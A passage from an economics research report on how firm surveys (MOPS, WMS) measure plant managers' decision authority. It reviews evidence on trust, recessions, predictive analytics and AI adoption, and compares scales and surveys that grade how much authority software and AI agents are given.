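| Pay rise of 10% or more | Both | 0.5 | 2 | 2.0 (0.8) | 0 |
| New products | Only at headquarters | 0 | 1 | 1.8 (0.8) | −1.0 |
| Pricing | Both | 0.5 | 2 | 1.75 (0.5) | 0.5 |
| Advertising | Only at headquarters | 0 | 1 | 1.4 (0.5) | −0.8 |
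| Capital spending | $10,000 to $99,999 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 (1.0) | 0.5 |
| Average | | 0.42 | | | 0 |

An index of 0 means that the Indiana plant has average authority for this sample, not that it has no authority or half of it. The second conversion keeps the average at 0 and rescales the other scores so that 1 is one standard deviation above the average.

The two methods also weight the items differently. On the 0-to-1 scale, moving one step on any of the five questions about place changes the average by 0.08. With z-scores, the effect depends on how much plants' answers to the question vary. If headquarters starts to share in Indiana's hiring, the hiring z-score falls by 2 and the average by 0.33. If it takes over large pay rises completely, the pay z-score falls by 1.25 and the average by 0.21. Hiring has the larger effect because most plants in this sample do their own, so a plant that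 doesn't is more unusual. This weighting suits an economist who wants to rank plants, but it doesn't mean that hiring matters more than pay.

Z-scores are a poor measure of change over time. If every plant gave up control of pricing to headquarters between two waves, and an analyst standardized each wave separately, the average plant would score 0 both times. To see the change, the analyst would have to standardize the second wave with the first wave's averages and standard deviations, or use the 0-to-1 scale. An index meant to show whether software was gaining authority would have the same problem.

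A single score hides the pattern of answers behind it. The Indiana plant averages 0.42 with full control of one decision and none of two others. A plant that answered "both" to all five questions about where decisions are made, and could spend less than $1,000 without permission, would also average 0.42. An analyst interested in a particular decision, such as pricing, has to look at the answers to that question.

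### What "both" leaves out

The answer "both" can mean that headquarters and the plant must agree on every case, or that each settles some cases alone.

Suppose three other plants, in Dayton, Toledo and Akron, each need to hire 90 machine operators and 10 engineers in a year. In Dayton, the plant manager picks all 100 and headquarters must approve them, but it refuses only 2. Toledo has the same rule, and headquarters refuses 40. In Akron, the manager hires the operators without asking anyone, and headquarters hires the engineers. All three plants could truthfully answer "both" to item 18, and each would score 0.5. Yet the manager's choice is hired for 98 of the jobs in Dayton, 60 in Toledo and 90 in Akron, and only the Akron manager can hire anyone without permission.

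A WMS interviewer would probably give the three plants different scores. Akron would score 5, because the WMS question is about shopfloor workers and the plant has complete authority over them. Dayton would score 3 or 4, because headquarters hardly ever refuses, and Toledo would score below 3.

Even a breakdown by type of case wouldn't show how much authority each side has. If a plant sets prices for 200 small customers while headquarters handles two national chains that bring in 70 percent of revenue, the plant makes nearly all the pricing decisions but sets prices for less than a third of revenue. A question about the share of decisions would make pricing look decentralized, while one about the share of sales would make it look centralized.

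The ambiguity may affect the other answers too. The Dayton manager might tick "only at headquarters", because nobody is hired without its approval, or "only at this establishment", because approval is nearly automatic. In Fama and Jensen's terms, the plant initiates the hire and headquarters ratifies it, and the form doesn't specify which step counts as making the decision.

Item 23 largely avoids the problem because it asks for the purchase size above which a plant needs permission, so the answer directly describes a split by size. A plant with a $50,000 limit decides alone below that figure and needs headquarters' approval above it. The answer doesn't show how often headquarters gives that approval, and it may approve every request or refuse most of them.

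### What testing found

Before each of the first two waves, the Census Bureau held cognitive interviews, in which people answer draft questions and explain how they understood them and reached their answers. It held 27 for the 2010 survey. For 2015, testers visited 32 establishments in two rounds. *Findings and Recommendations from the Second Round of Cognitive Testing* (Pick and Brennan 2015) covers the last 14 of those visits. The testers asked people to put questions in their own words and to rate their confidence in their answers from 1 to 5.

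People had the clearest trouble with the filter question. In 2010 some thought it was about whether headquarters had moved since 2005. Pick and Brennan found that most people understood it in 2015, but a few made the same mistake and a few others didn't know what "headquarters" meant. They suggested separate questions for each year. The Census Bureau instead removed the opening words "In 2010 and 2015", which had seemed to prompt people to compare the two years.

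A mistake on this item does more damage than one on a later item because it can drop the plant from the index. Someone who thinks the question is about a move, and knows that headquarters has stayed where it was, may tick "yes" for both years. Under the form's instructions, that person then skips every question on hiring, pay, products, prices, advertising and capital. Nothing in the data shows that the plant should have been included.

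During the 2010 testing, the Census Bureau merged two of the draft answers to item 23 into "under $1,000". One was for plants that needed authorization for every purchase, and the other was for plants with a limit of $1 to $999. The difference in money is trivial, but the merger removed the only answer on the form that meant a plant had no authority over spending.

On item 26, some people found the word "data" vague, and one manager objected to an answer choice that grouped headquarters with the company's other plants. "We compete with other plants in our company," he told the testers. The Census Bureau responded by naming headquarters first in that choice but kept the two together.

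The published record contains no findings on items 18 to 22, which supply five of the six parts of the index. The lack of findings is only weak evidence that people understood these items, because Buffington and colleagues warn that the 2010 record is incomplete. The testers passed on some findings orally. In 2015 they went back to only one item in this section, the filter. Most of the 2010 interviews at companies with several sites also took place at headquarters or an administrative office, although the finished form went to plants. Nothing in the record indicates that anyone asked respondents what they meant by "both".

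Respondents who understand the wording of a question may still interpret it differently from its designers. *Essays on the Management and Organizational Practices Survey* (Ohlmacher 2017) raises this problem with the items on bonuses. The designers wanted to know what share of workers would qualify for a bonus in normal conditions, but some plants may have reported the share who got one that year. The two figures could differ widely in a recession. Ohlmacher is writing about management practices, but the items on authority seem open to the same confusion. For example, a plant that launched no products in 2015 has to base its answer to item 20 on the company's policy, or on a guess at it.

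### Two managers at the same firm

To measure the noise in the WMS index, Bloom and colleagues interviewed 72 firms twice. The second time, a different interviewer spoke to a different manager at a different plant. The two decentralization scores had a correlation of 0.513, where 1 would mean they always moved together and 0 that they were unrelated.

If every plant in a firm had the same authority, and the errors in the two interviews were independent, this would mean that about half of the variation in the index was real and half was noise. In a simple regression, that much noise would shrink the estimated effect of decentralization to about half its true size. The noise is therefore less of a problem for researchers who find a relationship despite it than for anyone who wants to know how much authority a particular plant has.

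The figure probably understates how reliable a single interview is, because plants in the same firm differ. Aghion and colleagues cite evidence of considerable variation within firms, and a company may well trust one plant manager more than another. Two managers who describe their plants differently may therefore both be right. The design can't separate real differences between plants from error, because the manager, the plant and the interviewer all changed between interviews.

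The correlation is uncertain because it comes from only 72 firms, and a standard calculation gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.32 to 0.67. The researchers checked whether errors were larger at very centralized or very decentralized firms and found no sign of it, so extreme scores don't seem to be the result of random error.

If the errors in two interviews were independent, averaging the answers would raise the reliability from 0.51 to 0.68, according to the usual formula for combining two equally noisy measures. Interviewing two people at each plant would roughly double the survey's cost.

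The 0.513 figure applies only to decentralization. The WMS management score comes from other questions and could be more or less reliable. For example, two managers might agree on how often the plant reviews its targets but disagree about who really sets its prices.

A natural way to test the MOPS's reliability would be to compare forms that two people completed separately for the same plant, but no such correlation seems to have been published for its items on authority. A result for the 16 management items would not show whether the authority items are reliable, because the management items concern practices that people at the plant can see for themselves, while the authority items also depend on what happens at headquarters.

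### Who fills in the form

WMS interviewers question a plant manager. The MOPS form is addressed to the plant manager, but someone else may complete it. When Pick and Brennan asked people at plants who should fill it in, the consensus was the plant controller, who runs the accounts. Controllers said they would ask a colleague in operations about anything they didn't know.

A controller should know the spending limit in item 23, because enforcing it is part of the job. The same person may be less sure how often headquarters interferes in hiring, and may report the written rule instead. If so, accountants' answers would lean towards formal authority and plant managers' answers towards real authority. This is a guess, but comparing two respondents per plant could test it.

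If the post office returns a plant's form as undeliverable, the Census Bureau sends it to the company's administrative office. Pick and Brennan also recommended that the bureau follow up on missing replies through the corporate office. As a result, the data mix plants' accounts of their own authority with headquarters' accounts of what it has delegated.

*Testing for Local Management Autonomy* points out that many surveys send questions about a whole organization to its head office, so researchers have to work out whether the reply represents the organization or only the person who wrote it. Headquarters and the plant could disagree in either direction. Headquarters may believe that it has delegated pricing while the plant manager feels obliged to clear every change. Or headquarters may have a rule that it approves all hires, which the plant stopped following years ago. The MOPS does not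 report a correlation between head-office and local answers, so there is no way to tell which kind of disagreement is more common or how much mixing the two sets of answers matters.

The law requires companies to respond, which keeps the response rate high but doesn't ensure careful answers. One firm that the testers visited was not a manufacturer, but had been completing the Census Bureau's annual survey of manufacturers "so the Census wouldn't threaten us and leave us alone".

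### Remembering five years back

Each MOPS form covers two years, so the 2015 wave also asked about 2010, and the 2010 wave about 2005. This lets researchers study change without waiting for another wave, but it relies on respondents' memory. When Census Bureau experts reviewed the first draft, they recommended dropping the earlier year. The bureau kept it because measuring change was one of the survey's main aims.

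Buffington and colleagues report that people who had been in their jobs for at least five years had little difficulty answering for the earlier year. Newer arrivals said they would ask a colleague, leave the earlier column blank or repeat their current answer. The online version may have added to the problem by displaying a warning whenever someone left the earlier year blank. People could ignore the warning, but some didn't realize this. Buffington and colleagues caution that some may have felt obliged to invent answers for a year before their plant existed.

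When respondents copy their current answer into the column for the earlier year, companies look more stable than they are, and the data are consistent with this. Aghion and colleagues estimated how closely a plant's decentralization in one year follows its decentralization the year before. A value of 1 would mean that differences between plants last indefinitely. The estimate was 0.965 in the MOPS and 0.707 in the WMS, whose interviewers had returned to some of the same firms in 2009 and 2010.

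The difference between the two surveys' rates compounds over time. After five years, 84 percent of a plant's distance from the average would remain at the MOPS rate, but only 18 percent at the WMS rate. Aghion and colleagues think the true rate is between the two. Faulty recall raises the MOPS figure, and random error lowers the WMS figure because two noisy interviews will differ even if the firm hasn't changed. This range is too wide to show whether companies reorganize slowly or quickly.

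The problem also affects studies that need a baseline. To study the 2008–09 recession, Aghion and colleagues measured how decentralized American plants had been before it, using answers about 2005 that respondents gave in 2011, after the recession.

Near the end of the 2015 form, respondents report the year they started working at the plant. An analyst could use the start year to exclude the 2010 answers of anyone who arrived after 2010, although this would also discard answers from newcomers who had asked someone who was there.

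## What the answers have shown about technology and authority

Two studies link the decentralization index to facts outside the survey, which suggests that it is not mostly noise. The index is higher for companies based in places where people trust one another, and it predicted which companies would cope best with the 2008–09 recession. Later work using the MOPS found that plants relying more on forecasting software tend to leave fewer decisions to their managers. The 2021 form then added questions about AI.

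### Trust and delegation

Bloom and colleagues collected their WMS interviews to find out why companies delegate more in some countries than in others. American, British and Swedish firms delegated the most to their plant managers, and firms in Asia and Greece delegated the least. They suspected that trust was part of the reason. A chief executive who expects plant managers to take bribes from equipment sellers will want to approve purchases herself, even if the managers know more about the machines.

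The researchers measured trust with the World Values Survey, in which people choose between "Most people can be trusted" and a more cautious answer. A region's trust score is the share who choose the trusting answer. They matched each firm to the score for the area around its headquarters, because the people there decide how much to delegate.

Trust that was one standard deviation (12 percentage points) higher went with about 0.15 standard deviations more decentralization, or 0.07 after the researchers accounted for country, industry, size, education and the interviewer. On the adjusted estimate, going from the least trusting region in the data (Assam in India, 13 percent) to the most trusting (Norrland in Sweden, 76 percent) would add 0.37 standard deviations, and most of the differences in decentralization between firms have other causes.

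A comparison of regions can't show that trust causes delegation, because a trusting region may also have better courts or schools. The researchers therefore looked at foreign subsidiaries. A Swedish company's plant in California would typically have more authority than a French company's plant there, although the courts and schools around them are the same. For 422 subsidiaries, the researchers also knew how much people in one country trust people from the other. This let them control for the general characteristics of the parent company's country and the plant's region, and look only at the relationship between the two. Trust still predicted delegation, even when they used only the part of trust that the two countries' religious similarity could explain. That step assumes that religious similarity affects delegation only through trust, which is debatable because countries with similar religions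 may also have similar business customs.

Two details make it less likely that the index reflects national differences in how managers answer questions by telephone. Interviewers spoke to managers in the local language and asked who owned the firm only at the end, so they had little chance to favour plants with Swedish parents. Trust also mattered more than three times as much when the chief executive worked at a different site from the plant manager. This makes sense if trust replaces supervision, but a national habit of sounding independent should not vary with the chief executive's location.

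### Delegation in a recession

Aghion and colleagues asked whether delegation affects how companies perform in a crisis. One view was that headquarters should take control, because plant managers won't volunteer to cut their own budgets. The other was that the people closest to customers should decide, because conditions change fast in a recession.

The study covered 1,330 firms in ten countries from the WMS and 8,774 American plants from the MOPS, and used data on how decentralized each one was before the recession. It measured how hard the recession hit an industry by the change in the industry's exports. In WMS industries where exports fell, sales shrank by 8.2 percent a year at decentralized firms and 11.8 percent at centralized ones. Where exports held up, the two groups hardly differed. The pattern was nearly the same among the American plants, where the gap between decentralized and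 centralized plants was 3.5 percentage points wider in the industries that were hit than in the others.

The argument for a causal effect is that firms' structure in 2006 was not a response to the recession, because few firms saw it coming and none could reorganize quickly. The researchers also ran the same comparison on the years before the crisis, to check that decentralized firms had not always done better in these industries, and found no relationship.

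The study can't rule out that firms that delegated also had some other advantage that only matters in a crisis. The result held after controlling for size, education and the quality of management, but plant managers may differ in ways that surveys don't record. When the researchers used regional trust to isolate the effect of delegation, the estimated effect became about seven times as large, with a wide margin of error. That method works only if delegation is the only way trust helps firms through a recession. But suppliers in a trusting region might also be more willing to wait for payment, which would help a centralized firm just as much.

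The American sample also leaves out plants that closed during the recession, because the Census Bureau sent out the forms in 2011. In the WMS, centralized firms in the worst-hit industries were more likely to go bankrupt. If the same was true in the United States, the MOPS data miss some of the worst results of centralization and understate the benefit of delegating.

None of this means that companies should always delegate. In the WMS, decentralized firms grew faster only in industries whose exports were growing by less than about 8 percent. Two-thirds of firms were in such industries during the recession, compared with 12 percent before it.

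Authority over new products and marketing accounted for most of the benefit, while authority over hiring and investment made little difference. Aghion and colleagues explain this with a model in which headquarters tries to judge a plant manager's choices from the results. Suppose the manager can launch a product that should earn $10 million or one she prefers that should earn $8 million, and luck adds or subtracts up to $2 million. If she picks the worse product, it will earn less than $8 million half the time, and headquarters will know that she chose badly. In a turbulent market, luck might add or subtract up to $5 million. Headquarters can then be sure she chose badly only if the product earns less than $5 million, which happens one time in five. Because headquarters is much less able to correct her, it gains less from keeping control.

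The data fit this account. Delegation helped where plants began adding and dropping products faster than before, but it gave no significant protection where demand fell and the range of products stayed stable. The model also implies that delegation should become less attractive if headquarters can interpret noisy information more accurately, which better data might make possible.

### Knowing the answer or asking for it

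Computers can shift authority toward plant managers or toward the chief executive. The standard explanation comes from the economist Luis Garicano, whose theory Bloom and colleagues adapted for their study of trust. A company can train plant managers to solve the problems that constantly arise in their plants, which costs money, or it can let them pass those problems up to the chief executive, which takes up her time. The most efficient arrangement is usually for managers to learn to solve the common problems and ask about the rare ones.

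The chief executive's time limits how many plants she can run. If plant managers solve a share *s* of their problems, and handling all of one plant's problems would take a fraction *h* of her time, the number of plants is

*n* = 1 / [(1 − *s*)*h*]

Suppose *h* is 0.5 and managers solve 80 percent of their problems. Each plant then takes up a tenth of her time, and she can run ten. If a better database lets managers solve 90 percent, she can run twenty. If a better network instead halves the time she spends on each problem, she can keep ten plants and let their managers solve only 60 percent.

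Plant managers can make more decisions themselves when information is easier to get, but easier communication moves decisions up to their superiors, because managers can ask instead of deciding. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2014) tested this in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, using data on American and European manufacturers. Plant managers had more autonomy where firms used enterprise resource planning, software that gathers a company's stock, orders and costs in one place. Production workers had more autonomy where they used computer-aided design and manufacturing. Both groups had less autonomy where firms used data networks, which make it easier to consult superiors. A survey that only counted computers would have combined these opposing effects and might have shown no effect at all.

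Forecasting software is hard to place in this scheme. A forecast of next month's demand for boxes tells the plant manager something she didn't know, which should help her decide for herself. But headquarters in Chicago can see the forecast just as easily, and it may now contain much of what she used to know and headquarters didn't, such as which customers were about to order more.

### Predictive analytics and the plant manager

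Labro, Lang and Omartian (2023), in *Predictive analytics and centralization of authority*, examined which effect was stronger. Using confidential Census Bureau data on more than 25,000 manufacturing plants, they compared the plants' use of predictive analytics with how much their companies let them decide. Predictive analytics uses statistical models to forecast things such as demand, production or staffing needs. An earlier version, *Predictive Analytics and Organizational Architecture*, reports that the use of predictive analytics rose markedly between 2010 and 2015.

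Their measure of delegation covers the kinds of decision in the MOPS index: staffing and pay, advertising, prices and new products, and capital spending. Plants that used more predictive analytics had less authority over these decisions. Headquarters also took more control of which data the plants gathered, and the plants spent less on managers' pay. The payroll result is useful because the way respondents understood the answer "both" is unlikely to explain it. The Kenan Institute's *Increased Use of Predictive Analytics Is Re-Shaping the Factory Floor*, a summary of the research from Labro's university, reports the shift for both marketing and staffing decisions but gives no effect sizes, so it doesn't show whether a typical plant lost all of its control over one decision or only part of it.

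Labro's explanation is that the data become "a substitute for the private informational advantage of the plant manager". Headquarters can forecast local demand without asking the plant manager, so it has less reason to let the manager set prices. It can also judge the manager more closely. Plants with more predictive analytics had more accurate targets, and their companies tied bonuses, promotions and dismissals more tightly to measured performance. The researchers had expected weaker incentives, since a manager who makes fewer decisions would seem to need less incentive to make them well.

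In Fama and Jensen's terms, headquarters strengthened its monitoring while taking over more of the decisions. Companies also used more part-time and temporary factory workers with irregular hours, a change Labro calls "uberization".

The association between analytics and centralization has several possible explanations besides the one Labro favours:

- Causation may run the other way. A headquarters that has already decided to take control of pricing needs a forecast, so it buys the software.
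- New owners may be responsible for both changes. Family firms used less predictive analytics than professionally managed ones. If a family sells its box company to a large corporation, the buyer may install its own forecasting system and its own approval rules in the same year.
- The production system may matter. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, distinguish plants that make goods to order from plants that make them for stock. Making to order relies on workers who deal with exceptions as they arise, whereas making for stock relies on forecasts. Plants that make for stock might therefore use more analytics and delegate less, whatever the effect of the software.

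Comparing each plant with itself five years earlier would control for its production system, which rarely changes once a factory is running, but not for a change of ownership. The comparison would also depend on what respondents in 2016 recalled about 2010, because the MOPS had no section on data until the 2015 wave.

The researchers addressed reverse causation. According to the working paper's abstract in a U.S. Census Bureau listing, the results held in an analysis based on increased government demand for data. Their reasoning is presumably that a plant that starts collecting data for a regulator isn't doing so because headquarters wants more control, so if the plant's authority still shrinks, the data are the more likely cause. But regulation could also reduce a plant's authority directly. A company facing new safety rules might give compliance to a specialist team at headquarters, and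 that team might then make some decisions the plant used to make.

Companies also had a good reason, unrelated to authority, to buy the software. Plants that adopted more predictive analytics held less inventory and shipped more. *The Power of Prediction* (2021), based on a Census Bureau survey of over 30,000 plants, found that users sold up to $918,000 more than competitors with similar inputs. A company might adopt analytics to increase sales and only later notice that it no longer needed to consult the plant manager.

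The evidence best supports the descriptive finding that authority tended to move towards headquarters when American factories adopted forecasting tools. There is also a plausible reason why the tools would cause this. The data do not show whether people at headquarters or their software then made the decisions. If a pricing team in Chicago studies the forecast and chooses a price, the respondent ticks "headquarters". The respondent may do the same if the software turns its own forecast into a price, and the index then falls by the same amount. Some of the apparent centralization could therefore be delegation to software, although this was probably uncommon in 2015.

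Lehmann (2026), in *HR analytics*, a study of Swiss organizations, allows that software that analyses staff data could weaken local managers by reducing what only they know, or "even take over decision-making processes". It could also strengthen them by giving them new information about their staff and making it easier for their superiors to see what they are doing. A superior who can check a manager's work takes less risk in letting her make decisions.

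### The AI questions on the 2021 form

Predictive analytics in these studies mostly means statistical forecasting. The main source on AI itself is the 2021 MOPS. McElheran and colleagues reported in 2026 that 22.8 percent of plants used AI, and their longer 2025 draft shows that this figure comes from the 2021 wave. Members of the research team helped the Census Bureau write the questions, and 68 percent of plants responded.

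The form defines AI as a system that senses its surroundings, learns from them, and then predicts, recommends or decides something "for an objective that is determined by humans". The quoted phrase was a response to testing. McElheran and colleagues report that people resisted the idea that the technology might choose its own objectives, and answered more confidently once the definition ruled this out.

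This definition is useful for a survey about authority because it distinguishes setting a goal from deciding a case. But it treats predictions, recommendations and decisions as equivalent. A plant whose AI forecasts a breakdown and a plant whose AI shuts the machine down would both count as AI users.

Respondents answered two sets of questions about their use of AI. The first covered six business functions: production scheduling and monitoring, quality control, environmental and safety compliance, equipment maintenance, logistics, and sales forecasting. Respondents at plants that used AI reported whether they used it "up to 50%", "more than 50% but not all" or "all or nearly all" of the time. The second covered technologies, including machine vision, speech recognition, automated guided vehicles and AI-enabled robots. Respondents reported how much of the plant's direct production each technology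 covered, with a separate answer for testing and piloting. The researchers wanted both sets because some managers know that their maintenance software contains AI but couldn't name the technique, while others have trained a machine-vision system themselves.

As McElheran and colleagues describe them, both sets of questions measure how widely a plant relies on AI, and neither distinguishes advice from decisions. A plant manager who relies on AI for half of her production schedules and never reads them has delegated more than one who relies on it for all of them but reads each one before it goes to the shop floor. The second manager would still report heavier use.

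None of the decisions in the authority index is among the six functions in the AI questions, either. Sales forecasting comes closest, since a forecast can influence a price. An analyst therefore could not match the use of AI in pricing to who sets prices.

In the same wave, the U.S. Census Bureau put the questions on where decisions are made into a single table and removed the write-in answers, according to its formal justification for the survey, *2021 Management and Organizational Practices Survey* (2021). The Ohio manager could have written "pricing software" under "other" in 2015, but the 2021 form gave her no way to mention it. The bureau also dropped every question about conditions five years earlier. Respondents no longer have to recall those conditions, but researchers who want to study change must now link the 2021 answers to those from a 2015 form with a different layout.

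### What plants with AI looked like

AI was much rarer in 2021 than the older technologies it builds on. McElheran and colleagues report both the share of plants that used a technology at all and the average intensity of use, which accounts for how much each plant relied on it.

| Technology | Plants with any use | Average intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Information stored in digital form | 91% | 64% |
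| Descriptive statistics, such as dashboards | 73% | 52% |
| Predictive analytics | nearly 65% | 30% |
| AI | about 23% | about 8% |

The survey took place before ChatGPT and similar tools were available, so it mostly covers AI that inspects parts or predicts breakdowns. The share of plants using AI also depends on which technologies are counted, and it falls to 13 percent with a narrower list from another Census Bureau survey. When managers gave reasons for not using AI or for delaying its use, 43 percent cited cost, 28 percent had trouble finding a use for it, and about 1 percent cited uncertainty over regulations or standards.

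Plants that used more AI were initially less productive. With many other characteristics held constant, a plant one standard deviation higher on the researchers' AI index produced 1.33 percent less from the same inputs. A second estimate was designed to separate the effect of AI from the characteristics of the plants that adopt it. It compared plants by whether their managers had reported a lack of AI expertise as a barrier, because plants without that barrier used more AI. The estimated loss was about 44 percent.

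That figure should be treated with caution because McElheran and colleagues apply it only to plants whose adoption depended on having the expertise, and don't regard it as typical. Another problem is that a plant that has never considered AI has no reason to report a shortage of AI expertise. If such plants are less productive for other reasons, the method would overstate the losses from AI. The direction of the result is more convincing, because several methods produce it and because plants with more AI also accumulated unfinished goods and bought more robots, as one would expect during a difficult reorganization. For some plants, the losses were temporary. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2 percent higher growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021.

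Older plants lost the most, and about half of their loss was associated with abandoning structured management practices, such as regular performance reviews. Many of these practices collect what workers know. In a car factory the researchers cite, workers wrote problems on a whiteboard and managers used the notes to change how the line ran. AI may have displaced routines like this, and some authority may have been lost with them. But a plant could also neglect its reviews during a disruptive project without anyone losing decision rights.

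The researchers could have tested this more directly, because the same form records where decisions are made. They controlled for management practices, education, union membership and whether the plant shares a site with headquarters, but not for the decentralization index.

The finding that predictive analytics centralizes authority may not apply to AI. The two technologies overlap only partly, since a plant one standard deviation higher on predictive analytics is only 0.39 standard deviations higher on AI. They also seem to suit different kinds of management. Labro and colleagues found that plants using predictive analytics tied bonuses, promotions and dismissals more closely to performance. McElheran and colleagues found that plants with more of these practices used less AI, after accounting for predictive analytics. These findings don't contradict each other, because the studies cover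 different years and control for different variables. But if the two technologies go with different ways of rewarding managers, they may also go with different levels of managerial authority.

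## Existing measures of how much authority machines have

The 2021 MOPS recorded how much a plant used AI and where its company made decisions, but no item connected the two. Other groups have tried to measure the connection more directly. Engineers grade systems by how much each system leaves to a person. The OECD has surveyed managers about which of their tasks software now does. At least one AI developer has studied records of what its customers and staff leave to its models.

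### Scales that grade a system

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale in 1978, for people operating undersea equipment from a distance. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for companies to sort their own AI agents by risk, traces the long history of such scales back to theirs. It has ten levels, which later papers usually word roughly like this:

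- at level 1, the computer gives no help;
- at levels 2, 3 and 4, it offers a full set of options, then a few, then a single suggestion;
- at level 5, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves;
- at level 6, it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action within a set time;
- at level 7, it acts and then tells the person;
- at levels 8 and 9, it tells the person only if asked, and then only if it decides to;
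- at level 10, it decides everything and ignores the person.

For a study of authority, the most important step is from level 5 to level 6. At level 5 the machine sends an order only if a person approves it, but at level 6 it sends the order unless the person objects in time. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the person finds out afterwards. This doesn't change who made the decision, though a manager who never hears about a decision can't reverse it.

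In 2000 Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens pointed out that the ten levels mostly describe one part of a job, choosing what to do. They proposed rating four functions separately, each from low to high: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A camera that counts bottles would rate high on the first and low on the others. With four ratings instead of a single number, a system that does a lot of work doesn't automatically look powerful. The functions resemble Fama and Jensen's steps, but approval by a second person isn't a separate function.

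Newer scales grade AI agents. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, name each of their five levels after the role left to the user:

1. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help.
2. A collaborator shares the planning and can take over the agent's work at any time.
3. A consultant gives preferences and expertise when the agent, which now leads, requests them, but may have no way to take over.
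4. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants sign-off for a consequential action.
5. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, but can't otherwise change what the agent does.

To show that the level is a design choice, they describe one agent at all five levels, with the same model, tools and request for research on the economic impact of generative AI. At level 1 the user searches for reports and the agent offers to summarize them, while at level 5 the agent delivers a finished report. The scale therefore separates an agent's ability from its permission to act, as a measure of authority must.

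Feng and colleagues, however, define the user as whoever makes the initial request, and that can be another AI agent. If a planning agent at the box company told a purchasing agent exactly what to order, the purchasing agent would be at level 1, the lowest on the scale, even if no person had seen the order. A survey that used these levels would have to specify that the user is a person.

Similar scales also use the same words differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several of them. In one, "consultant" is the AI's role at level 2, where it contributes only when a person calls on it. In the scale by Feng and colleagues, the person is the consultant, at level 3, and the agent is in charge. A respondent who ticked "consultant" on a survey that didn't explain the term could mean either.

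### One purchasing system, three grades

Suppose the Ohio box plant has software that buys starch, ink and other supplies. It tracks stock and suppliers' prices, forecasts what the plant will need, and picks a supplier and a quantity. It sends orders of up to $5,000 by itself and emails the plant's buyer a copy. For larger orders, it prepares the paperwork and waits for the buyer to approve it. The table gives one reasonable set of grades for this system.

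| Scale | Orders up to $5,000 | Larger orders |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Level 7: acts, then tells the buyer | Level 5: acts if the buyer approves |
| Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens: gathering information | High | High |
| Analysing information | High | High |
| Choosing an action | High | Medium |
| Carrying it out | High | High |
| Feng and colleagues | Level 4, for the system as a whole | Level 4, for the system as a whole |

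On the 1978 scale, the software gets two grades because it treats two kinds of order differently. On the agent scale it gets only one, because an approver is by definition someone the agent consults about some actions and not others. A single grade is simpler to report, but it doesn't show which actions the company requires the agent to consult the approver about.

If the software places 900 small orders a year averaging $1,000 and 100 large ones averaging $40,000, it decides 90 percent of the orders without a person but only 18 percent of the spending. If the company raised the limit to $50,000, the software would control far more of the money, but every grade would stay the same because it would still act alone below the limit and need approval above it. Item 23 of the MOPS would capture the equivalent change in a plant manager's authority because it records the limit itself. The grades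 would also stay the same if the buyer approved all 100 large orders without reading them, which would give the software real authority over those orders. Feng and colleagues list this kind of rubber-stamping among the problems that designers of level 4 agents still have to solve.

Designers, auditors or researchers assign these grades one system at a time, and nobody collects them across companies. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates", each stating the highest level at which an agent may operate in a given setting. A certificate would give only this maximum, so it would not show whether a customer had set the agent to ask permission more often.

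They also propose a test for assigning the level. An agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a pass mark, a user gives it a little more help in each new round until it passes, and the level depends on how much help it needed. But an agent can fail the first round because it isn't good enough or because its designers told it to wait for approval, and these reasons have very different implications for its authority. The test also takes place outside the company that will use the agent, though that company's rules determine what the agent may decide.

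### What managers report about software that manages

The largest survey close to this subject is about algorithmic management, meaning software that fully or partly automates tasks human managers used to do. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States, and published the results in February 2025 in *Algorithmic management in the workplace*. In a summary, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, the OECD describes the data as the first of their kind from employers to be both representative and comparable across countries.

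The survey counted a firm as using algorithmic management if it had any of 15 kinds of tool. Four instruct workers, for example by allocating shifts or assigning clients. Seven monitor things such as workers' speed, location, tiredness and the tone of their calls. The other four evaluate workers, by setting targets, rewarding good performance, penalizing poor performance or keeping a leaderboard.

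| Share of managers whose firms use | United States | Four European countries | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one tool | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| Tools that instruct | about 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Tools that monitor | about 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Tools that evaluate | about 90% | 35% | 11% |

More than three-quarters of the American managers reported ten or more of the 15 tools. Those figures are far higher than the Census Bureau's finding that about a fifth of American businesses use AI, but the two surveys measure different things. Many of the tools in the OECD survey contain no AI, and the OECD's definition includes software that only collects data about workers, so a digital time clock could qualify. The OECD attributes the high rates to its broad definition.

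The definition also does not distinguish between full and partial automation. A plant where software automatically sends out next week's shifts and a plant where a supervisor rewrites the software's draft both use a tool to allocate work schedules, but only the first lets software decide who works when.

Across all six countries, 14 percent of firms used software to penalize poor performance and 23 percent used it to reward good performance. Firms may be more reluctant to let software discipline people because it could do more harm, but the OECD notes that regulation and workers' attitudes can also hold adoption down. These figures don't show how many of the firms that used software to penalize poor performance let it impose the penalty.

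Some of the opinion questions come closer to measuring authority. Sixty percent of managers thought the tools had improved the quality of their own decisions, partly because they had more autonomy to make them. This need not conflict with the finding by Labro and her co-authors that predictive analytics is associated with less authority for plant managers, because "autonomy" here is a manager's own impression. A manager may feel freer because a dashboard saves her a call to headquarters, even if headquarters has taken over pricing. The managers were also judging their own decisions, which most people do generously.

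Among managers whose firms used the tools, 28 percent said it was unclear who was accountable when a decision was wrong, and 27 percent had trouble following the software's logic. The accountability complaint, which was the most common, is useful evidence for a study of decision rights because it suggests that some companies use software in decisions without settling who is accountable for them. But it doesn't show whether the software or a manager made the wrong decision.

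It makes sense to ask mid-level managers about the tools they use, but they may not know how headquarters has configured them. Workers know different things. A warehouse worker, for example, knows that an app assigned the shift, but probably not whether a supervisor approved it first. Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues report on AIM-WORK, a 2024–2025 survey on digital monitoring and algorithmic management that is representative of the working-age population in all 27 European Union countries.

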